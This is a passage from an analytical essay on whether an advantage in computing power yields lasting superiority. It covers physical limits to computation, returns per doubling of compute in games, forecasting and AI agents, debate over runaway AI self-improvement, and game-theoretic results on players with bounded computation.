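In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum energy cost for erasing information. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, gives the reasoning. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one. If a computer resets a bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, the difference has to survive somewhere else, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The least heat that erasing one bit can produce is

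E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (The same formula puts an energy price on trying every key of a cipher.)

An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one operation on 16-bit numbers, roughly 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. But a multiplication erases many bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that an extremely lean circuit would switch about 30 transistors for an operation on 4-bit numbers. The number of switches grows with the square of the number of bits, so 16-bit numbers would need 16 times as many, or 480. If each switch erased one bit at the minimum energy, the H100 would use about 500,000 times the minimum for the whole operation, which leaves room for 19 doublings of energy efficiency.

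Real chips can't get close to the Landauer minimum, the theoretical least energy needed to erase a bit. Ho and colleagues studied CMOS, the circuit type used in nearly all processors today, and added up the energy for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum to hold a bit reliably. The wires are a bigger obstacle, because a modern chip contains kilometres of them and their capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed since 2007. Shorter wires and lower voltages would help, but at very low voltages there is little difference between a transistor's on and off states.

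Since nobody knows how far each of these quantities can improve, Ho and colleagues gave each a range and repeatedly drew random values from the ranges. Their central estimate was that CMOS chips could become about 207 times as efficient as the H100, which is 7.7 doublings, with a one-standard-deviation range of 5.4 to 10 doublings. If efficiency doubles every two years from 2023, it would stop improving around 2038, give or take five years.

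This also limits how cheap compute can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If the chip were free, a dollar would buy 11 times as much compute. If the free chip were also 207 times as efficient, a dollar would buy about 2,300 times as much, or 11 doublings. After that, compute could get cheaper only if electricity got cheaper.

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, such as AND, whose output doesn't always reveal its inputs. Reversible operations, such as NOT, can be run backwards and have no minimum energy use. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done using only reversible operations, so in principle a computer can recover nearly all the energy it uses. Lloyd notes that engineers have built reversible circuits that waste much less energy than ordinary ones. But correcting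 errors still uses energy. Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their estimate because they would require substantially different chips.

### Limits of matter and of the universe

Reversible computers would still face a speed limit. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a distinguishably different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most

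2E / πħ

operations per second. Splitting the work among more processors doesn't help, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly.

Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer. Turning its entire mass into usable energy would give 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Such a machine would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. With ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, he estimated about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. An AI chip such as the H100 performs about 10¹⁵. If its module weighs about a kilogram, it is 83 doublings from the limit for ordinary matter and 119 from the absolute limit. (Counting the thousands of logic operations inside each multiplication would remove about 12 doublings.)

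How long hardware can keep improving depends less on the exact physical limits than one might expect. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity imposes tighter limits than Lloyd's, by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation. If computing power doubles every two years, even a limit a billion times tighter would be reached only 60 years sooner.

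A civilisation could also use more than one kilogram of matter, but the supply within reach is finite. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, distant galaxies will eventually recede too fast for anything sent from them to arrive here. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman imagine self-copying machines that spread out at almost the speed of light, convert all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. The total energy collected would be about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. An accelerating universe also has a lowest temperature, so the minimum energy per bit, kT ln 2, never falls to zero. Dividing the total energy by this minimum gives a maximum of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the entire future.

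Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's Law cannot last more than 600 years for any civilisation, because the accelerating expansion of the universe limits the total information a civilisation can ever process. A rough check gives about the same figure. If Colossus 2 performs 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second, each operation processes one bit and the rate doubles every two years, that total is reached after about 302 doublings, or 605 years. The calculation assumes that the expansion keeps accelerating for ever. If it doesn't, Moore's Law must still end eventually, because machines spreading at the speed of light could reach only a volume that grows with the cube of time, which is slower than exponential growth in the long run.

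| Limit | Starting point | Improvement left | Doublings | Years, at two per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of CMOS chips | H100 | 207 times | 7.7 | 15 |
| Compute per dollar with free CMOS chips | H100 | 2,300 times | 11 | 22 |
| Landauer's minimum, 480 erasures per operation | H100 | 500,000 times | 19 | 38 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | H100 | 10²⁵ times | 83 | 166 |
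| One kilogram turned entirely into energy | H100 | 5 × 10³⁵ times | 119 | 237 |
| All energy within reach | Colossus 2 | 10⁹¹ times | 302 | 605 |

If the cosmological limit holds, premise 2 is false, and so is the literal claim of unbounded growth. In practice, the nearer limits matter more. A government planning for the next twenty years can ignore a limit 600 years away, but it may well see CMOS chips stop improving. Before that happens, compute may also become a thousand times cheaper, which could be enough to change what computers can do in a conflict.

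### Whether a new technology will take over

Kurzweil answers such forecasts by arguing that new computing technologies have always replaced exhausted ones. In his account, integrated circuits are the fifth technology on a single exponential curve, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. As each earlier technology approached its limits, the pressure to find a successor grew until one arrived. By this reasoning, the exponential growth would continue on a new technology after present chips reach their limits.

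The record up to 2000 supports him. Ho and colleagues cite measurements by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, who found that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000. That period includes the changes from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits.

After 2000, the doubling time for energy efficiency lengthened to 2.7 years. Over twenty years, the old rate gives an improvement of about 10,000 times and the new one about 170 times. Nothing restored the old pace after Dennard scaling ended. Chips specialised for AI came closest, with efficiency doubling about every two years, but part of that gain can't be repeated. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses roughly ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier needs, so removing all the overhead would yield a little over three doublings. Designers have also saved energy by shortening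 numbers from 32 bits to 16, 8 and sometimes 4, but a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit.

Kurzweil's curve was also drawn in hindsight through technologies that had already succeeded, so it doesn't show what the next one will be or when it will be ready. Friedman and Hanbicki point out that the measure of computing power changes with the machines, from abacuses to punch-card readers, and that any technology appears to grow exponentially over a long enough time. Five technologies are also a small sample from which to infer a law.

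Candidates for a sixth paradigm include circuits that use light or the spin of electrons, circuits that calculate inside the memory, and reversible logic. The CMOS estimate leaves these out, so Kurzweil could be right that computing will pass its limit of 7.7 doublings. But any successor that erases information would still reach Landauer's minimum after about 19 doublings, and a reversible one would face Lloyd's limits. A sixth paradigm could therefore postpone the end of the growth, perhaps by more than a century, but not prevent it.

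Continued growth also requires the successor to be ready when CMOS chips stop improving. If reversible chips came twenty years later, compute per dollar would stop improving in the meantime, long enough for a late follower to catch up.

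## What each doubling of compute buys

Premise 4 is that a wider lead in computing power keeps leading to better outcomes. Even if hardware keeps improving, this depends on how much each doubling of compute improves performance, and a machine with twice the compute rarely does its job twice as well. In the fields with the longest records, each doubling has come with a roughly fixed gain in performance.

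### Sixty years of records from five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected figures on compute and performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Most earlier research on the value of computers measured the money spent on them, whereas Thompson and colleagues counted operations or, for chess, the positions a program examines per second.

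They rated chess and Go programs on the Elo scale, where the difference in points between two players determines their expected score against each other (1 for a win, half for a draw). For weather, they used the average error in temperature forecasts by the US agency NOAA. For proteins, which are chains that fold into three-dimensional shapes, they used a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. For oil, they used the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells. In each field they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute, so the slope gives the improvement that went with each tenfold increase in compute.

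| Field | Gain per tenfold compute | Gain per doubling | Variation that compute explains | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 73 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 74 points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecast | 0.33°F less error | 0.10°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 2 points | 87% | 5 |
| BP's exploratory wells | 43 percentage points | 13 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

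When performance rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, each equal gain multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. The error of a three-day forecast fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Lowering it by one more degree would take about a thousand times as much compute, or twenty years of Moore's Law. Thompson and colleagues argue that exponential growth in compute has mattered so much because it turns steeply diminishing returns into steady progress. Chess programs, for example, have gained about 38 Elo points a year since 1957.

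Some of the 242 points probably come from better software, even though compute statistically explains 88% of the variation. Software improved in the same years as hardware, and two quantities that both rise for decades will correlate even if neither causes the other. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop computer would have played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him a few years later.

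As a check, they repeated the analysis on the changes between successive data points, which removes the shared upward trend. The slope for Go held up fairly well, at 209 points, and the slope for three-day forecasts fell to 0.21°F. But the chess slope fell to 93 points and explained only 3% of the variation, and the effect on forecasts four to seven days ahead was no longer statistically significant. This is a harsh test, because programmers need time to exploit a new machine. Their main evidence for causation comes from engineering trials. NOAA, for instance, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast. When planning its hardware, the Deep Blue team also expected a gain of about 200 Elo points per tenfold increase in speed.

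The other two fields have weaker data. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough information to work out the compute used. The oil result comes from BP alone, because the records of three other companies were too short or too erratic. BP's compute grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 points per tenfold increase, that growth would add 228 percentage points to its success rate, which is impossible on its own. The estimate therefore relies on the further assumption that, with a fixed amount of compute, success falls by 14 points a year as the easy oil runs out.

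All these records end between 2017 and 2021. Thompson and colleagues expected progress to slow as Moore's Law broke down, but compute per dollar for AI chips has kept up with Moore's Law. The gains these records show per doubling of compute may also not hold for newer methods. In weather forecasting, programs trained on past weather, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023), now beat the leading physical simulation on most measures and need about a minute on one chip for a ten-day forecast.

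### From Elo points to odds

Elo ratings make it possible to calculate what compute is worth against an opponent. If the two players have ratings r₁ and r₂, the first player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400))

Suppose that a player's rating rises by s points for every tenfold increase in compute, so that r = s × log₁₀ C plus a constant. The constant cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other, which leaves r₁ − r₂ = s × log₁₀(C₁/C₂). Putting this into the formula and rearranging gives the odds:

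E / (1 − E) = (C₁/C₂)^(s/400)

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) sets out this link between ratings and compute. The link is the ratio form of the contest function, with m = s/400. For games, at least, the ratio form need not be a guess, because it follows whenever ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of compute.

With the chess figure of 242, the exponent is about 0.6. Twice the compute then gives odds of 1.52 to 1, or an expected score of 60%. Ten times the compute gives 80%, and a hundred times gives 94%.

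A constant compute ratio gives constant odds, as in any contest of the ratio form. Suppose one program has twice the compute of another, and both then get a thousand times as much. Each gains 726 points and would score more than 98% against its former self, but the program with more compute still scores 60% against the other.

However, the chess record mixes programs by different authors from different decades. The outcome of a contest depends on how two rivals of the same period compare. Controlled experiments can vary the compute while keeping the method the same.

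### Experiments with board games

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. The game is easy to make harder or easier by changing the board size. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself. He varied the networks' size and training time, saved 2,800 versions during training, and had each pair of versions for the same board size play 1,024 games. To set the top of the skill scale at perfect play, he matched the best versions against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

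For each amount of training compute, Jones took the best rating that any network reached. On every board, these best ratings start near the level of random play, rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and flatten at perfect play. During the rise, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points. Jones summarised this by saying that a side with twice the compute wins about two-thirds of the time.

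Jones noticed that a simple game gives the same two-thirds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 2 numbers and the other draws 1, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three. In general, the odds equal the compute ratio, which means an exponent of 1 and a slope of exactly 400. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for anyone who makes several independent attempts at a task and keeps the best. Jones wondered whether skill at Hex might consist of having a pool of strategies proportional in size to compute, but he treated the match as a coincidence until someone tested other games.

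Neumann and Gros found that compute helped less in two other games. They trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four and Pentago, which are both about making lines, and rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players. The exponent was 0.55 for both games, or 220 rating points per tenfold increase in compute. They also noted that Jones's own data imply an exponent of about 1.3 instead of 1, so a side with twice the compute should win at Hex slightly more than two-thirds of the time. They could not explain why compute helps so much more in Hex, although Jones had made his networks deeper as well as wider and they had only made theirs wider.

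| Estimate | Elo points per tenfold compute | Exponent | Expected score with 2× compute | Expected score with 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |
| Chess programs since 1957 | 242 | 0.61 | 60% | 80% |
| Go programs since 1990 | 246 | 0.62 | 60% | 80% |
| Best of several random draws | 400 | 1 | 67% | 91% |
| Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 70% | 95% |

The experiments measure compute used in training, while the chess record measures speed during play. Jones found that one can replace the other. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the compute per game. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) shows a similar exchange in chess, where a small network that searched four or five moves deep kept up with a larger one that had been 100 to 250 points ahead in shallow searches. A side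 that lacks the compute to train the best program may therefore make up the difference by letting a weaker one search longer.

However, extra computing power can make a player weaker. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that players of checkers and of Oware, an African board game, improved as their networks grew, up to a point, and then got worse. The Oware players had not reached perfect play, because others trained with different settings were stronger. In both games, many different openings lead to the same few endings, and the largest networks learned those common late positions better at the expense of early positions that matter more.

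### Where the returns run out

Once a program plays perfectly, more compute can't improve it. A network reached perfect play on the 9×9 Hex board after less than three hours of training on one graphics card, and a rival with a thousand times as much compute could not have played better. A lead in compute stops mattering once the follower also reaches the best possible performance, as with the programs that read handwritten digits.

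Chess programs already gain less from each doubling of compute, though they are not known to play perfectly. In tests on the chess programmers' site rebel13.nl, the program Komodo Dragon 2.5 played copies of itself that had more time to think. Going from one second to two added 55 Elo points, and the next three doublings added 47, 44 and 34. The side with twice the time has an expected score of 58% at the first doubling and 55% at the last. A twofold advantage in compute loses value as both sides get faster, so Moore's Law slightly weakens the leader's position.

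Draws are the likely reason. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe of chess, a player only needs to be good enough not to lose. Stockfish's developers model games between equal copies of the program, which is one of the strongest. In their model, the chance of a draw is close to 100% when Stockfish rates the position as level.

Extra compute can also stop improving play long before play is perfect if it all goes into one network. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network that had reached about 2,370 Elo gained about 3 points on average from another 9.2 hours of training. Jones's straight line depends on moving to a larger network when a smaller one levels off.

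In weather forecasting, the obstacle is chaos. Small errors in the starting conditions grow by a roughly constant factor each day until they swamp the forecast. Suppose that the error doubles every τ days. A forecast that starts with an error ε then remains useful, meaning that its error stays below some limit Δ, for

τ × log₂(Δ/ε)

days. Halving the initial error adds τ days to this, no matter how small the error was before. But halving the distance between the points of a simulation, in all three dimensions, takes eight times as much compute. So even if the error shrinks in step with that distance, compute has to grow exponentially for the forecast to extend by a fixed number of days. A finer simulation does nothing about errors in the measurements it starts from, either.

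In the NOAA data, a seven-day forecast has an error about 1.8°F larger than a three-day forecast made with the same compute, or 0.45°F for each extra day. If a tenfold increase in compute removes a third of a degree, forecasting one day further ahead with the same accuracy takes roughly 23 times as much compute, or nine years of Moore's Law. An army with four times its enemy's compute would therefore forecast the weather less than half a day further ahead, and twenty years of faster computers on both sides would not change that lead.

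Many problems that involve choosing among combinations get exponentially harder with size. If each player in a game has ten possible moves per turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means a million. Each extra turn takes ten times as much compute, so doubling compute adds less than a third of a turn. In Hex, the compute needed for perfect play rises sevenfold each time the board grows by one row and one column. At the pace of Moore's Law, that increase takes 5.6 years.

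Extra compute helps more when the work grows more slowly with a problem's size. If the work grows with the square of the size, each doubling of compute allows a problem 1.41 times as large. As compute grows exponentially, the size a computer can handle does too, at half the rate.

### Where the returns jump

Sometimes a small increase in compute makes a task possible for the first time. Oil companies have mapped underground rock since the 1950s by sending sound waves into it and working out its structure from the echoes. For a long time they mapped only flat slices, because a full three-dimensional calculation had too many unknowns for the computers they could afford. By 1982 computers had become cheap enough for the full calculation. Thompson and colleagues cite a success rate of 70% for wells drilled with three-dimensional maps and 30% to 35% for wells drilled without them. A company that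 could afford the calculation a few years before its rivals would have had those years to find the better fields.

In the Hex experiments, a network also needs a minimum amount of training compute to play better than at random, and this minimum rises fourfold with each step in board size. Above the minimum, Jones looked for sudden jumps in performance as a sign that a program had hit on some key insight, but found none. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved greatly after small increases in training time and then levelled off. The two findings are compatible because each of Jones's networks also followed an S-shaped curve, and his smooth line appears only when one takes the best of many networks of different sizes.

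A steady rise in strength can suddenly change who wins. After Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. Go programs had been gaining about 84 points a year since the 1970s, but that hardly mattered to professional players until the programs reached their level.

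### Whether complexity rules out runaway intelligence

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argued that an AI could not improve itself in a runaway process because the computing needed to solve hard problems grows faster than the problems themselves. His example was simulating molecules. A dollar buys trillions of times as much computing as it did in the 1950s, but the simulations are still hard because even with the fastest and crudest methods, the computing needed grows with the square of the problem's size. Naam thought designing a mind was probably at least as hard.

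A small calculation shows how this would stop a runaway. Let "intelligence" mean the ability to do AI research, and suppose that a team with an intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. If the difficulty of building an AI were proportional to its intelligence, that AI could build one with an intelligence of 4 in the same time, followed by 8 and 16. But if the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, the AI does twice the team's work and reaches only 2.83. Its successors reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the sequence never passes 4. One of Naam's readers plotted several such cases, and growth leveled off in nearly every one where difficulty rose more steeply than in proportion to intelligence.

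The result holds only if the amount of computing stays fixed. If each generation also has twice as much compute as the one before, the sequence is 2, 4, 8, 16 again, even with squared difficulty. Naam acknowledged that his curves left out the general benefit of Moore's Law. They are therefore evidence that an AI couldn't rapidly improve itself overnight on the machines it already has, but much weaker evidence about an AI whose owners keep buying more machines.

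In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes Naam and disputes nearly every step from "the problem is hard" to "the consequences will be small". He objects, for example, that people rarely need exact solutions. The standard example of a hard problem is finding the shortest route through a set of cities, whose worst cases quickly become infeasible to solve as the number of cities grows. Yet programs have found the shortest route for as many as 85,900 cities, and a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible for 1,904,711 places around the world.

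Another objection is that small advantages can decide contests. A horse that wins a race by a fraction of a second gets the whole prize. Gwern also points out that small advantages add up. By their ratings, the chess program Komodo should have scored 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak in 2014, but it would have won 99.8% of five-game matches. In chess, a side with twice the compute wins about 60% of single games, so it would win about 98% of 101-game matches if there were no draws.

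Gwern's two objections are in tension, though. If a method that needs little compute gets within 0.05% of the best possible route, a rival with a million times as much compute can gain only that last 0.05%. A gain that small matters to a shipping company with very thin profit margins, but in most conflicts it would be a negligible advantage. Good approximations mainly help the side with less compute, except where being better by any margin is enough to win.

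Naam is right that a doubling of compute improves performance only a little, and the records from chess and weather forecasting support this. His argument doesn't show that the consequences must also be small, because performance relative to an opponent can matter more than performance by any absolute standard. Gwern concludes that we can infer little from complexity theory about what people or machines can do in practice. That is a good reason to reject Naam's argument, but it isn't evidence that a runaway will happen. It doesn't support an unlimited advantage either, because a side that already wins 98% of its matches can raise its win rate by at most two percentage points.

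### Returns to computation in current AI models

AI models in 2026 show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues studied AI agents, language models that write programs, test them and revise them over long sessions. They chose 14 problems that have no known best answer but on which a computer can score every attempt, such as packing shapes tightly or making a piece of code run faster. Four agents from different companies, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, worked on each problem five times. Each session could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

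The researchers put the problems on one scale by comparing the best solutions found with different numbers of tokens and converting the results into Elo ratings. Making independent attempts and keeping the best would gain 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Several of the agents gained more than that at first because they learned from their earlier attempts. But their gains shrank as the sessions went on, and by the largest budgets all four agents were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase.

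Restarting can work better than continuing one long session. On a packing problem, three parallel sessions with a combined budget of 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points. They also beat ten short sessions by 355 points, so restarting too often can hurt. Anyone can make more independent attempts, so a gain of 400 points per tenfold increase in compute is close to a guaranteed minimum on tasks where a computer can identify the best answer. This no longer holds once attempts start to tie at the best possible score.

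These returns do not yet match those of the best people. In a programming contest that ran for days, the agents levelled off, while the ten strongest human contestants kept improving and eventually overtook them. A large Elo gain can also correspond to a tiny practical improvement, because a slightly better score can be enough to win. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve set a record for packing 26 circles into a square by raising the score from 2.634 to 2.635.

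How much a lead is worth therefore depends on what you measure. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared a large developer that increases its spending exponentially with a small one that spends the same amount every year and benefits only from better chips and algorithms. They proved that on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the gap between the two shrinks to zero, even though the ratio of their compute grows forever. On a measure without a maximum, the gap lasts unless the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), an extremely slow rate, where C is compute.

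The same ability can fall on either side of this line, depending on the user's needs. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving an AI model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Going from 98% to 99% correct therefore takes the same increase as going from 99.8% to 99.9%, although the second step adds only a tenth of a percentage point. A programmer who checks an AI's work every few hours will soon see little difference between the large developer's model and the small one's. A programmer who wants to hand over the longest possible task will keep noticing the difference, because a long task fails if any of its many steps goes wrong.

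In that comparison, the large developer's compute grows faster than the small one's. If both grow at the same rate, as they do under Moore's Law alone, the gap between the developers stays constant on any measure that rises with the logarithm of compute. On a measure that rises with a power of compute, the gap widens while the ratio stays the same. The length of task that AI models can complete appears to be such a measure. If the leader's model can complete four-hour tasks when its rival's can complete one-hour tasks, the leader's will reach 40 hours when the rival's reaches 10. Whether that is a bigger advantage depends on whether any task that matters to the competition takes between 10 and 40 hours.

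## Games in which the player with more computing power wins

Premise 1 is that the side with more compute wins contests. In board games it usually does, by a margin that depends on the game. Theorists have also built simpler games in which two players differ only in how much they can compute, so any advantage must come from compute. These games support the premise, but often only when the difference in compute is enormous. In some of them, the weaker player can cancel the advantage by tossing a coin.

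### Predicting an opponent's next move

Hibbard's game has two players, an evader and a predictor. In each round, each writes down a 0 or a 1 without seeing the other's choice. The predictor wins the round if the symbols match; otherwise the evader wins. Both players are computer programs that can look back over all earlier rounds.

The programs have a limit on their running time, which may grow as the game goes on, for example to n² or 2ⁿ steps by round n. Hibbard proved that for any such limit there is a predictor that eventually beats every evader within it, meaning that after some finite number of rounds the predictor never loses again.

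The proof uses brute force. In round n, the predictor lists every evader program up to n symbols long and runs each one for the permitted time. It discards those whose moves don't fit the game so far and predicts the next move of the first program left. Each wrong prediction eliminates the program that produced it. Only finitely many programs come before the real evader's on the list, so the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. Reversing every output turns the same program into an evader that eventually escapes every predictor within the time limit.

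So either role can win if it has enough compute to simulate every possible opponent. There are about 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of up to n binary symbols, which comes to 5 × 10¹²⁰ by round 400. Hibbard quotes an estimate by Lloyd that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations. The proof therefore doesn't show what happens when one side has four times, or a million times, as much compute as the other.

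Hibbard ran experiments to test whether smaller amounts of compute matter too. Two programs used lookup tables to learn each other's behaviour, and he measured each program's compute by the size of its table. The tables usually started at equal size, and after each round the winner's grew and the loser's shrank. He added occasional random moves so that outcomes would vary between runs, and he could also let the total table space grow. Over a broad range of settings, one program eventually took all the space and kept it, though he did not report win rates or table sizes.

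Hibbard concluded that the game is an unstable arms race. He thought that financial markets, economic competition, war and politics all contain versions of it, and that it might help explain growing income inequality. He worried that AI would give control to a small group of people.

The experiments are weak evidence for this, because they give winners bigger tables, which makes any early lead grow. A real contest works that way only if winning pays for more computers and the loser can't get them from somewhere else. The instability also went away when Hibbard made the random moves more frequent, and neither program could then keep all the space.

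### Players who are alike in everything else

In Benthall and Chuang's bit-counting game, both players get the same string of random 0s and 1s and must say how many 1s it contains. If only one player is right, that player takes the whole prize, and if both are right, they split it. The stronger player's program may take time proportional to the length of the string, so it can count the 1s. The weaker player's program must finish within a fixed time however long the string is, so it can't read a long string to the end.

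If the string has 100 bits and the weaker player can't read any of them, its best guess for the number of 1s is 50, which is right about 8% of the time. The stronger player is always right and expects 0.96 of the prize. If the weaker player's computer improves enough to read 90 of the bits, it can count the 1s among them and add five for the rest. It is then right about 25% of the time, and the stronger player still expects 0.88 of the prize. Once the weaker player can read all 100 bits, it is always right too, and each player expects half. A faster computer never helps the stronger player in this game, because that player could already count perfectly at the start.

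Benthall and Chuang call this kind of asymmetry trivial, since the weaker player fails only because it can't take in the data. In their other game, LetsPlay, both players can read everything but only one can always work out what to do.

In LetsPlay, each player must supply a program before a payoff table is drawn at random. The table describes a game in which both players have the same n options, one player's gain is the other's loss, and neither seat is better. Rock-paper-scissors is such a game with n = 3, but n can be any positive whole number. Each program reads the table and returns a mixed strategy, which is a set of probabilities for choosing among the options.

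The stronger player has enough time to find an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Symmetric games always have an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. For some tables, the weaker player doesn't have enough time to find a best reply to such a strategy. The proof that the stronger player comes out ahead has five steps.

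1. The stronger player uses the equilibrium strategy for whatever table comes up.
2. If the weaker player used the same strategy, both would expect 0, because the seats are equal and one player's gain is the other's loss.
3. No other reply can earn the weaker player more than 0. If one did, switching to it would pay, and the strategy would not be an equilibrium.
4. The weaker player's program can't find a best reply for every table, so for at least one table it returns something worse and expects less than 0.
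5. That table has some chance of coming up, and the weaker player can't make up the loss on any other table. Averaged over all tables, it therefore expects less than 0 and the stronger player expects more.

The advantage could be tiny. The proof needs just one failure by the weaker player, who might fail only on very large tables. If table sizes follow an exponential distribution, as Benthall and Chuang suggest, and average 10, a table with more than 1,000 options comes up about four times in 10⁴⁴ draws.

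Benthall and Chuang acknowledge this and also call the limits on the players contrived. They doubt how far the result applies to real computers, because they describe only how fast running times grow, not how many seconds they take. They also could not rule out that finding a best reply takes no longer than reading the table, in which case LetsPlay would be as trivial as the bit-counting game.

In both games, as in Hex, the difference in computing power stops mattering once both players can compute the best strategy. Linear programming, a standard method, finds the best strategy for tables like those in LetsPlay. Two modern computers would therefore tie on all but very large tables, even if one were a thousand times faster.

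### How much larger the stronger machine must be

Another line of research measures players' computing power by their memory. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) traces it to Abraham Neyman, who in 1985 modelled players as finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. An automaton that repeats the pattern 0, 0, 1 forever needs three states, and longer or more responsive patterns need more.

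In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993), Ben-Porath studied how much a player gains from extra states in zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, repeated many times. Every such game has a value, the average payoff that each side can guarantee by optimal play. Ben-Porath proved that as both automata grow, the result of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round, even if the size of one automaton is a polynomial function of the size of the other.

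This result matters for the argument from Moore's Law because the stronger player's advantage can shrink towards zero while the ratio between the two players' numbers of states grows without limit. This happens when the weaker player has n states and the stronger player has n³. The stronger player has a million times as many states when n is 1,000, and a trillion times as many when n is a million.

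A lasting advantage takes an exponentially larger machine. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, calculated the size for the game that Hibbard used. An automaton that beats every n-state opponent in all but finitely many rounds needs roughly 2ⁿ states, and 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n is enough. Beating every 20-state opponent therefore takes about a million states. If both players double their states, the leader has about two million but needs about a trillion to beat every 40-state opponent.

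Real computers store their states in bits, and b bits give 2ᵇ states. By Makarov's formula, a weaker player with b bits of memory can be sure of defeat only against a machine with about 2ᵇ bits. If b is 300, which is less than 40 bytes, the stronger machine needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰ bits. Lloyd's estimate, again quoted by Hibbard, is that the universe contains no more than 10⁹⁰. No machine could therefore beat every program that fits into those 40 bytes. (It could still beat any particular program that follows a simple pattern, and most programs that people write for such games probably do.)

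Even a player with unlimited compute has to watch its opponent before it can predict the opponent's moves. According to *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, such a player can effectively predict an automaton with k states once the game lasts much longer than k log k rounds. With logarithms to base 2, k log k is about 10,000 rounds for an opponent with 1,000 states and about 4 × 10¹³ rounds for one with 40 bits of memory. At one round per second, 4 × 10¹³ rounds would take over a million years. Game theorists conjecture that unlimited compute brings almost no advantage in games much shorter than k log k rounds.

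Chen and Tang (2015), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, showed that finding the best reply in a repeated game is in general NP-complete, even when the player knows the opponent's strategy and that strategy runs quickly. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. They also showed, under a standard assumption about memory, that no fixed multiple of the opponent's memory is always enough to carry out the best reply. Moore's Law keeps the ratio of two rivals' computing power fixed, so it can't guarantee the leader a best reply as strategies get more complicated.

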